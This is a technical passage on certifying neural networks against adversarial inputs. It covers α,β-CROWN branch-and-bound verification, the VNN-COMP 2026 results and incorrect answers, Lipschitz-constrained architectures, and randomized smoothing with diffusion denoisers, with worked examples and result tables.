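2. If not, it chooses an undecided ReLU and splits the region into one part where the ReLU is active and another where it is inactive.
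3. It computes a new bound for each part, in which the chosen ReLU is now exactly linear.
4. It discards every part with a positive bound and splits the others again. It stops when no parts are left, when it finds an adversarial example or when time runs out.

In the modified example, splitting once, on the second ReLU, is enough. If it is active, the lead is 2·x2 + 0.7, which is at least 0.2. If it is inactive, the lead is x1 + x2 + 0.7, which is at least 0.7 over the whole input region. Both bounds are positive, so the prediction is certified.

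The α in the verifier's name refers to the slopes of the lower lines. The best slope depends on the rest of the network. Suppose the same input z also reaches the output by another route, so that the lead is h − z/2. For z between −1 and 2, the lead's true minimum is 0, at z = 0. Replacing h with αz gives (α − 1/2)z, whose minimum is −1 for α = 0, −0.5 for α = 1 and 0 for α = 1/2. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, a step-by-step method like the one used in training.

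The β refers to multipliers that use the condition that defines each part. In the inactive part of the modified example, x1 − x2 is at most zero, but the bound of 0.7 came from x1 = 0.25 and x2 = −0.25, which violates this condition. The verifier can add β(x1 − x2) to the lead for any β ≥ 0. In the inactive part this term is never positive, so the sum never exceeds the true lead. At β = 1 the sum is 2·x1 + 0.7, which raises the bound from 0.7 to 1.2, the true minimum for that part.

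Every α between 0 and 1 and every nonnegative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop optimizing at any point without losing soundness. The calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, so a GPU can bound many parts at once, which is much faster than calling a linear-programming solver for each part.

The search skips most combinations of neuron states when its branches get a positive bound after a few splits. α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out impossible combinations, and uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. Verifiers for networks with only a few inputs often split the input ranges instead of the ReLUs.

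### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that 11 teams entered 13 tools. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had another six benchmarks with 245 instances. Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A tool can report that the property holds or give a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property. All the tools ran on cloud computers of equal cost.

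A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. The organizers scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, then added up the benchmarks. The regular-track results were:

| Tool | Properties reported to hold | Counterexamples | Incorrect answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 2,278.6 |
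| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 | 1,055.5 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 | 1,000.5 |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 0 | 984.5 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 665.3 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 | 650.3 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 | 450.8 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 | 0 |

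α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, and also won the extended track. That percentage depends heavily on safeNLP, a benchmark of tiny text classifiers that supplied 1,080 of the instances, all of which α,β-CROWN solved. Without safeNLP, it solved 91%.

Vibecheck came second in its first year. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it gave no incorrect answers on the regular track. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then computes linear bounds, without splitting. It solved 46% of the regular instances, including 149 of 150 in a malware-classification benchmark, so some benchmarks no longer distinguish good verifiers from simple ones. But on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, it found 33 counterexamples and proved no properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, so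 the lack of splitting may not account for the whole difference.

The 2025 competition was smaller, with eight teams, one of which withdrew, and 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN won that year too, solving 2,575 regular instances. Its total rose to 3,164 in 2026 mostly because the regular track added seven benchmarks from the 2025 extended track and one new benchmark. On the 16 benchmarks in the regular track both years, α,β-CROWN solved 2,615 instances in 2026, only slightly more than in 2025, although some of the instances had changed.

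Progress is clearer over a longer period. The competition still uses the ACAS Xu networks, with 186 instances. When these networks were first verified, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance.

### Incorrect answers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer on the regular track, but some may have only given invalid counterexamples or omitted them, rather than issued false certificates. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94 incorrect answers, 86 on safeNLP and eight on SoundnessBench, a benchmark designed to expose false proofs. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect answer was also on SoundnessBench.

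The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They can reject a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a tool can receive full points for a claim it hasn't proved. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs and reports that a property holds when the sampled range contains no violation. Its developer calls these reports "high-confidence but unsound", yet SobolBox scored 100 on two benchmarks.

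Two benchmarks address this problem more directly. SoundnessBench includes hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. SAT ReLU encodes 100 logical formulas as networks, much like the clause example above. Its creator knows which formulas have solutions.

On a benchmark of small vision transformers, ACT reported that the property held in all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. The benchmark's creators had removed images for which they found adversarial examples, and they warn that it may therefore not reveal unsound tools. ACT also solved only 49 of 200 CIFAR-100 instances, while α,β-CROWN solved 160. Without independent checks, ACT's perfect score is weak evidence that verifiers can now handle these transformers.

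Rounding also affects the results. In 2025, the organizers found that some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another, so they scored the tools twice, with no tolerance and with a tolerance of one millionth. The second rule accepted more counterexamples, which contradicted more of the tools' proofs. CORA's incorrect answers rose from 2 to 20, and SobolBox's from 55 to 437. In 2026, a counterexample that worked only within a small tolerance still earned full points, but it could no longer overturn another tool's proof. As a more lasting solution, Ladner and colleagues set a long-term goal of requiring each verifier to produce a proof that others can check.

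### Networks that remain out of reach

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to difficulty. These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the regular benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
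| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition, but some of its 18 instances allowed only a single pixel to change. Such a small perturbation leaves most ReLUs fixed as either active or inactive, so these results don't show that VGG-16 can be certified at the radii common on CIFAR-10.

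The transformers have far fewer parameters but include operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines, such as multiplying two sets of changing values together. The benchmark's creators had simplified them to two or three layers with three attention heads each. Even at ε = 1/255, α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 instances unsolved. The benchmark excluded images that plain linear bounds could easily certify, so the success rate on ordinary test images would be higher.

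The traffic-sign networks restrict many weights and activations to −1 or +1. A tiny change in a neuron's input can then flip its output, which makes linear bounds loose. No tool proved any property of these networks, although some of the nine instances that α,β-CROWN left unsolved may have undiscovered counterexamples.

Verification also limits the results of certified training at small radii. To build a new benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 cases. One CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 reached a certified accuracy of 66.04%, above AD-CERT's 65.08%. A wider version reached only 60.28%, but 14.33% of its images were undecided, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. At 8/255, the verifier timed out on only about 1.3% of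 images.

None of the 2026 benchmarks involved verifying a large language model. The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, comes closest. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that takes 30 numbers as input. A proof covers every point in a box of such numbers, but it doesn't cover the language model or a reworded sentence whose numbers fall outside the box.

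## Networks whose output can change only slowly

A verifier has to search for the true class's smallest lead because an ordinary network's scores can change very quickly as the image changes. If the network's design limits how quickly they can change, the lead on the unaltered image is enough to calculate a certified radius. This limit is called a Lipschitz constant. A network F, which turns an image into a list of class scores, has Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of images x and x′:

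‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Both distances are ℓ2 distances. With L = 1, an attacker who moves the image by 0.5 can move the list of scores by at most 0.5.

### From a lead to a radius

Suppose the top score leads the runner-up by m. The smallest change to the scores that removes this lead lowers the top score by m/2 and raises the runner-up by m/2. It moves the list of scores by √((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2. An attack of size ε moves the scores by at most Lε, so it can't change the prediction as long as

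ε < m / (√2 · L)

Every other class scores at least as far below the top class, so the same radius applies to all of them. With m = 1 and L = 1, the radius is 1/√2, or about 0.71. An attacker could therefore change one colour value by 180 of the 255 steps without changing the prediction.

Multiplying all the scores by 100 multiplies both m and L by 100, so the radius does not change. A large lead is therefore not evidence of robustness unless L is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, illustrates this with a CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary 56-layer network had a lead of 10.2 on the image, but the lead disappeared within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a lead of only 0.34 on the same image, which gave it a certified radius of about 0.24.

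### Why ordinary training gives useless bounds

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a general network is NP-hard, but an upper bound is easy to compute. A linear layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so its constant is 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound L for the whole network.

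After ordinary training, this product is usually far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the norms is 10 × 10 = 100, which makes the certified radius 100 times too small. The product is accurate only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, and the error can compound with every layer.

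Ordinary training does nothing to keep the true value of L small or to move the decision boundary away from the images, so a better estimate of L would not be enough. Researchers therefore build a limit on L into the layers and train the network to score the correct class well above the others within that limit.

### Layers that preserve distance

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing any distance, so a stack of orthogonal layers has a constant of exactly 1, and the product of the norms is no longer an overestimate. In the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, the first layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Its matrix is an orthogonal matrix multiplied by √2, so its norm is √2. The lead is the difference between the two neurons, and taking that difference also has a norm of √2. The lead's rate of change is therefore at most √2 × √2 = 2, so a lead of 0.3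 gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.15, which is exactly the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Gradient descent doesn't keep a matrix orthogonal. One early solution added a penalty to the loss for departing from orthogonality, but this makes the weights only approximately orthogonal. Most later methods train unrestricted parameters and convert them into a suitable matrix with a fixed formula. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) rescales the weights so that the norm is at most 1, and the trained matrices end up nearly orthogonal.

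Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use the formula

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and V holds the trained parameters. W reverses every direction spanned by V's columns and leaves the perpendicular directions alone. If V is the single column (1, 1), W turns the input (3, 1) into (−1, −3), which has the same length. V needs fewer columns than rows, because every invertible square V gives W = −I, so training can't change W. A narrow V also reduces the computation.

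Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. Making the grid orthogonal doesn't make the whole convolution orthogonal. BRONet, the network that Lai and colleagues built from these layers, uses a Fourier transform to convert the image and the weights into spatial frequencies. The convolution then becomes a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, and BRONet can apply the reflector formula to each matrix.

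Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) removed convolutions in *LipNeXt*. They proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves distances only if exactly one of its weights is nonzero and that weight is 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image, so LipNeXt shifts some channels by one pixel and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. It also trains these matrices directly. Each training step multiplies the current matrix by an approximately orthogonal one. After each pass through the training data, the program replaces the result with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

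Residual designs add a layer's input to its output. Bounding the two parts separately would give a Lipschitz constant of 1 plus the layer's own constant, so these designs control the sum in other ways. One family uses an added term that keeps the sum's constant at 1. LiResNet, a 2023 design, instead estimates each block's constant during training and penalizes the product of these estimates in the loss.

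Attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies parts of the input together, and a product such as x · x changes faster as x grows. Researchers have built modified versions with finite constants, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### What ReLU loses

ReLU satisfies the limit but discards information about negative inputs. For example, an unrestricted network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer, which maps x to (x, −x), has a norm of √2, and so does the second, which adds the two ReLU outputs. Dividing each layer by √2 to satisfy the limit gives |x|/2, so if the top class's lead over the others is based on this function, it is half as large as it could be.

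Most Lipschitz networks for ℓ2 therefore use MaxMin, which takes neurons in pairs and puts the larger value first. Applied to (x, −x)/√2, it gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2. Subtracting the second value from the first and dividing by √2 gives the full |x|, and both layers stay within the limit. LipNeXt does something similar by taking the absolute value of three quarters of its channels and leaving the rest unchanged.

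ReLU also works in some residual layers. For example, x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|, which never changes faster than x. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual ReLU networks with a constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with that constant. Whether the same is true for classifiers with several scores is still an open question.

Even with a suitable activation function, a network of limited sensitivity can't give every training image a large lead. Lai and colleagues support this with a bound in which the network's capacity to fit arbitrary labels shrinks in proportion as L does. Their loss function therefore reduces the weight on images that already have a large lead, so that training concentrates on the others. On CIFAR-100, this raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with ordinary cross-entropy to 0.284.

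### SortNet and ℓ∞ attacks

An ℓ∞ attack of size ε can change each score by at most Lε. It can lower the top score and raise the runner-up by that amount, so the certified radius is m/(2L), where m is the gap between the two scores. To keep L at 1, the absolute values of the weights entering each neuron can add up to at most 1.

*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proved that this restriction severely limits networks made of ordinary linear layers and activation functions that act on one neuron at a time. Suppose a classifier must decide whether any of d pixels is white, where black is 0 and white is 1. A neuron that weights all the pixels equally computes their average, which rises by only 1/d when one pixel of a black image turns white, whereas the maximum rises by 1. The paper showed that no network of the standard type can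 certify a radius above 1/(2d) on every example in such a task, whatever its size or activation function, although a radius of 1/2 is possible. For 3,072 pixel values, this limit is about 0.00016.

MaxMin can compute a maximum only by comparing values in pairs over many layers. Each SortNet neuron instead sorts all its inputs together. It adds a separate trained offset to each input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum, with each weight ρ times the one before. With ρ = 0.5 and sorted values of 5, 3 and 1, the neuron's output is 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.125 × 1 = 3.375.

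Sorting is slow, so the training program instead sets each value to zero with probability ρ and takes the maximum of the results. In the example, the maximum is 5 with probability 0.5, 3 with probability 0.25 and 1 with probability 0.125, so its average is also 3.375.

SortNet has a certified accuracy of 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, and a standard accuracy of 54.84%. Its certified accuracy is higher than that of AD-CERT, the best ReLU network in the comparison by Melis and colleagues, and also higher than the 36.69% of images that AD-CERT classified correctly under attack. SortNet is therefore more robust at this radius, although its standard accuracy is only about one point higher.

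The advantage doesn't extend to smaller radii. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the best SortNet version certified 56.94%, compared with 65.08% for the ReLU network, and on TinyImageNet at 1/255 it certified 18.18%, compared with 28.19%. SortNet uses fully connected layers rather than convolutions, which may put it at a disadvantage on images. Zhang and colleagues list convolutional versions as future work.

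### Results for ℓ2 attacks

ℓ2 papers usually report certified accuracy at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows ℓ2 distances of up to about 1.74, so the percentages below can't be compared with SortNet's.

The main CIFAR-10 results are:

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Standard accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
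|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 83 million | No | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

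Extra data helped more than the change of architecture. BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by 7.7 points when Lai and colleagues added four million images generated by a diffusion model, whereas without those images it beat LiResNet by 0.8 points. At 108/255, the extra images added 12 points. Without extra images, making LipNeXt four times larger lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset.

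Prach and Lampert's network still leads at 108/255 among those trained without generated images, with 49.0%, but its standard accuracy is only 71.6%.

On ImageNet at 36/255, the results are:

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 98 million | No | 47.3% | 35.3% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
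| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The block reflector orthogonal layers account for only 0.5 points of BRONet's 2.3-point gain over LiResNet. Lai and colleagues made their changes one at a time, adding these layers last. The new loss function added 1.3 points and a different pooling layer added 0.5.

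Hu and colleagues describe LipNeXt's gain at this radius as 3%, which matches its lead over BRONet trained without generated images. When trained with two million generated images, BRONet comes within half a point of the largest LipNeXt and has less than a twentieth as many parameters. LipNeXt might improve with the same data, but Hu and colleagues don't report that test on ImageNet.

A separate two-billion-parameter LipNeXt, trained for a radius of 1, certified 22.4% of images and had a standard accuracy of 41.0%. LiResNet certified 14.2% at that radius, but with only 51 million parameters. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling LipNeXt's width raised certified accuracy at this radius from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth stopped helping at around 64 layers.

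### Constants that are slightly too low

These certificates are deterministic only if L is an upper bound. Power iteration, a common way to estimate a layer's norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an L that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a study that found exploitable flaws in the code for GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance.

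Approximately orthogonal layers carry a similar risk. If each of 32 layers had a true constant of 1.001 instead of 1, the network's constant could be as high as 1.033, and the reported radii could be about 3% too large. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, and Brau and colleagues warn that its constant therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout training as well as on the final certification step.

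### The cost of a certificate

A Lipschitz network's certificate comes from the same scores as its prediction, so certification takes one forward pass. Interval bounds take about two passes and certify only a radius chosen in advance, while the Lipschitz formula gives a radius for each image. Branch-and-bound verifiers may run for 1,000 seconds on one image without reaching a result.

Zhang and colleagues measured how long different methods took to certify the whole CIFAR-10 test set on one graphics card. Interval methods took three to four seconds, and SortNet took eight because it has to sort properly at test time. An earlier convex relaxation took about two hours, and a mixed-integer programming method took roughly 28 hours.

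Randomized smoothing, which gives probabilistic ℓ2 certificates, needs thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image. As Hu and colleagues note, most researchers therefore test it on 1,000 images or fewer. Lipschitz networks avoid these repeated passes at test time, but only if the designer can choose the architecture and train the network from scratch.

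## Randomized smoothing of the input

Randomized smoothing gives a classifier of any architecture a certified ℓ2 radius. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on every noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer.

In this section, f is the base model, which classifies the noisy copies. The noise η is Gaussian with scale σ, so each colour value changes by an independent random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The smoothed classifier g is:

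g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest

Suppose σ = 0.5, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and f labels 90% of the noisy copies of a ship photograph "ship". An attacker who moves the photograph by a distance of 0.25 moves the cloud of noisy copies equally far. The old and new clouds share about 80% of their probability, so f must label at least 70% of the new copies "ship", and g still answers "ship".

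### From differential privacy to an exact radius

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) derived a certificate of this kind from differential privacy, which limits how much one record in a database can affect the output of a randomized computation. They treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their method, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to an early layer of the network and averages the class scores over many draws. The privacy guarantee limits how far an attack can move each average. If no allowed attack can change an average score by more than a factor of 1.5, a top score of 0.72 can fall only to 0.48 and a rival's score of 0.28 can rise only to 0.42, so the prediction stands. With Gaussian noise, the limit also includes a small additive term.

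PixelDP worked on ImageNet with Google's Inception network, which was far too large for the other certified defenses of the time. Its radii were smaller than necessary, however. Li, Chen, Wang and Carin improved the bound later in 2018, and Cohen and colleagues then found the largest radius that the class probabilities alone can justify. If f returns class A with probability at least pA, and every other class with probability at most pB, the radius is:

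R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ(1.28) is about 0.9, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

In the ship example, σ = 0.5 and pA is at least 0.9. The other classes share at most 0.1, so pB = 0.1 and Φ⁻¹(pB) = −1.28. The radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64, so an attacker could change one colour value by 163 of the 255 steps without changing the prediction. If no other class had more than 0.05, the radius would be 0.73.

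### Why the formula is correct

The proof considers the worst base model that fits the known probabilities. Let X be a random noisy copy of the original image x, and Y a random noisy copy of the attacked image x + δ. The model f labels X "ship" with probability at least pA, and the worst such model is the one that labels Y "ship" least often.

Imagine an opponent who designs f. The opponent has to label "ship" a set of images that contains X with probability at least pA, but wants this set to contain Y as rarely as possible. Suppose the images fall into only three regions:

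| Region | Probability of X | Probability of Y | Ratio of Y to X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

If pA is 0.9, the opponent does best by choosing regions 1 and 2, and f then labels Y "ship" with probability 0.6. Using part of region 3 instead would add four units of Y's probability for every unit of X's.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, extends this reasoning to continuous distributions. The opponent's best set consists of the points where the ratio of Y's density to X's is lowest, up to some cut-off. Any other set with at least as much probability under X replaces some of these points with points above the cut-off, so its probability under Y is at least as high.

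For Gaussian noise, the ratio at a point z is exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)). It rises steadily in the direction of the attack and doesn't change in any perpendicular direction. The opponent's best set is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and only the position s along the direction of δ matters. Measured from x, s has a mean of 0 for X and ‖δ‖ for Y, and a standard deviation of σ for both. The rest of the proof has three steps:

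1. The set where s ≤ σΦ⁻¹(pA) contains X with probability pA. It contains Y with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), so f returns class A for Y at least this often.
2. For a rival class, the opponent chooses the points with the highest ratios instead, where s ≥ −σΦ⁻¹(pB). This set contains X with probability pB and Y with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ), so f returns the rival for Y at most this often.
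3. Class A stays ahead if the first probability exceeds the second. Because Φ always increases, this means Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ, which rearranges to ‖δ‖ < R.

In the ship example, at least 78% of copies are still labelled "ship" after an attack of size 0.25, and only an attack of size 0.64 or more can lower that share to 50%.

The opponent's worst model is an actual classifier, so no formula that uses only pA and pB can give a larger radius. For the linear classifier in the first section, the formula gives the true radius at any noise level. Suppose an image is at distance 2 from the boundary. With σ = 1, f gives the same answer on 97.7% of the copies, so R = 1 × 2 = 2. With σ = 2, it gives the same answer on 84.1%, so R = 2 × 1 = 2. A neural network's boundary is usually curved, so its smoothed version may be robust beyond R.

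### The certification algorithm

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. **Select a class.** Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent answer as the candidate.
2. **Sample.** Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns the candidate. New copies are necessary because the candidate may have won the first round by luck.
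3. **Take a lower confidence bound.** From the count, calculate a value that exceeds the true pA in at most 0.1% of runs.
4. **Certify or abstain.** If this value is above 1/2, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(value). Otherwise, abstain.

The last step sets pB to 1 − pA, which simplifies the formula to σΦ⁻¹(pA). When the remaining votes are split among several classes, this radius is smaller than the one the original formula gives.

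If σ = 0.5 and the candidate gets 90,300 of the 100,000 votes, the lower bound on pA is just over 0.900 and the radius is 0.64. With the same share but only 10,000 votes, the lower bound is 0.893 and the radius is 0.62.

Sampling also caps the certified radius, because even if all n copies receive the same label, the true pA could be slightly below 1. At a failure probability of 0.001, the lower bound on pA is 0.001^(1/n), which is 0.99993 for 100,000 samples. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, no image can have a certified radius above about 3.8σ. Raising the cap to 5σ would take about 24 million samples.

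Classifying an image takes far fewer noisy copies than certifying it. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify an image and 0.15 seconds to classify one from 100 copies. With 100 copies, the procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies. An attacker can cause an abstention by moving an image until the top class has barely more than half the votes, because the certificate only rules out a wrong answer from g within the radius.

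### Smoothing a model that has never seen noise

The proof uses only how often f returns each class, so the base model can have any size or design. The same reasoning works for other random changes. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), for example, applies it to noise in the training labels.

A useful radius still requires f to recognize noisy images. On a photograph with 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 194, roughly 300 times the certified radius in the ship example. An ordinary classifier is not trained on such images and often mislabels them. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained a standard 50-layer network on noisy images with the same σ. It certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5.

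In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which removes the noise with a separate network before running an ordinary pretrained classifier. The denoiser and the classifier form the base model f, so the theorem applies unchanged. Their denoisers were too weak for the method to match Cohen's network, and it certified only 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to recover pictures from noise. At timestep t, the model is trained on images multiplied by √α with added noise of variance 1 − α, where α depends on t. Dividing such a noisy image by √α gives the original image plus noise of variance (1 − α)/α, so they chose the timestep at which this variance equals σ². With σ measured on the diffusion model's pixel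 scale, σ = 0.5 gives α = 0.8.

Diffusion models usually remove noise over many steps, but Carlini and colleagues used one. Repeated steps produced sharper images with invented details that could change the class, while one step produced blurry images that were mostly faithful to the original. The diffusion model also removed noise better than a denoiser trained at a single noise level, because it had learned from many levels. On CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.5, a classifier reached 60.1% accuracy with a denoiser trained only at that level and 72.3% with an ordinary diffusion model.

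Later experiments support using a single step, at least when the alternative adds fresh noise at every step. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that the extra variance from additional steps consistently lowered accuracy on ImageNet. A deterministic sampler avoids this variance. In one of Carlini's tests at σ = 1, such a sampler raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per image instead of once.

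### Choosing the noise level

A larger σ raises the cap on the radius but destroys more of the image. Carlini and colleagues measured this trade-off on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 10,000 samples per image:

| σ | Standard accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 | Certified at 2.0 | Certified at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
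| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros result from the sampling cap, which is 3.2σ with 10,000 samples, or 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 for the three rows. Most papers report the best σ at each radius, so one published row may combine results from two or three classifiers.

One remedy is to choose σ separately for each image, but this can invalidate the certificate. If g uses σ = 0.5 on the original image, the proof covers a nearby image only if g uses σ = 0.5 there too, and an attacker might find one where it uses another value. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, solve this with a second smoothed classifier that predicts the best σ for each image. Smoothing certifies a radius within which this σ stays constant, and the final radius is the smaller of that and the radius certified for the class prediction.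 The failure probabilities of the two certificates add up, so each is allowed half of the total 0.001.

On ImageNet, this system certified 60.6% of images at a radius of 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0, 33.6% at 1.5 and 17.0% at 2.0. This was more than the best earlier method with variable σ certified at every radius except 2.0, where the earlier method certified 25.2%. In the same experiments, Carlini's pretrained models with a fixed σ of 0.5 certified 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% at the first three radii, and with a fixed σ of 1 they certified 24.0% at 2.0. The variable system is useful when one classifier has to cover both small and large radii, but it doesn't improve on the best fixed σ at any of the four.

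### Results since 2022

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, combine the denoiser and the classifier in one transformer called rRCM. They first train it to produce similar internal features for the same image at neighbouring noise levels. They then fine-tune it to classify images at one chosen σ. The table compares their largest model with the earlier results on ImageNet and with Sun's system:

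| Base model | Year | Samples per image | Standard accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-layer network trained on noise | 2019 | 100,000 | 67% | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Diffusion model and pretrained classifier | 2022 | 10,000 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
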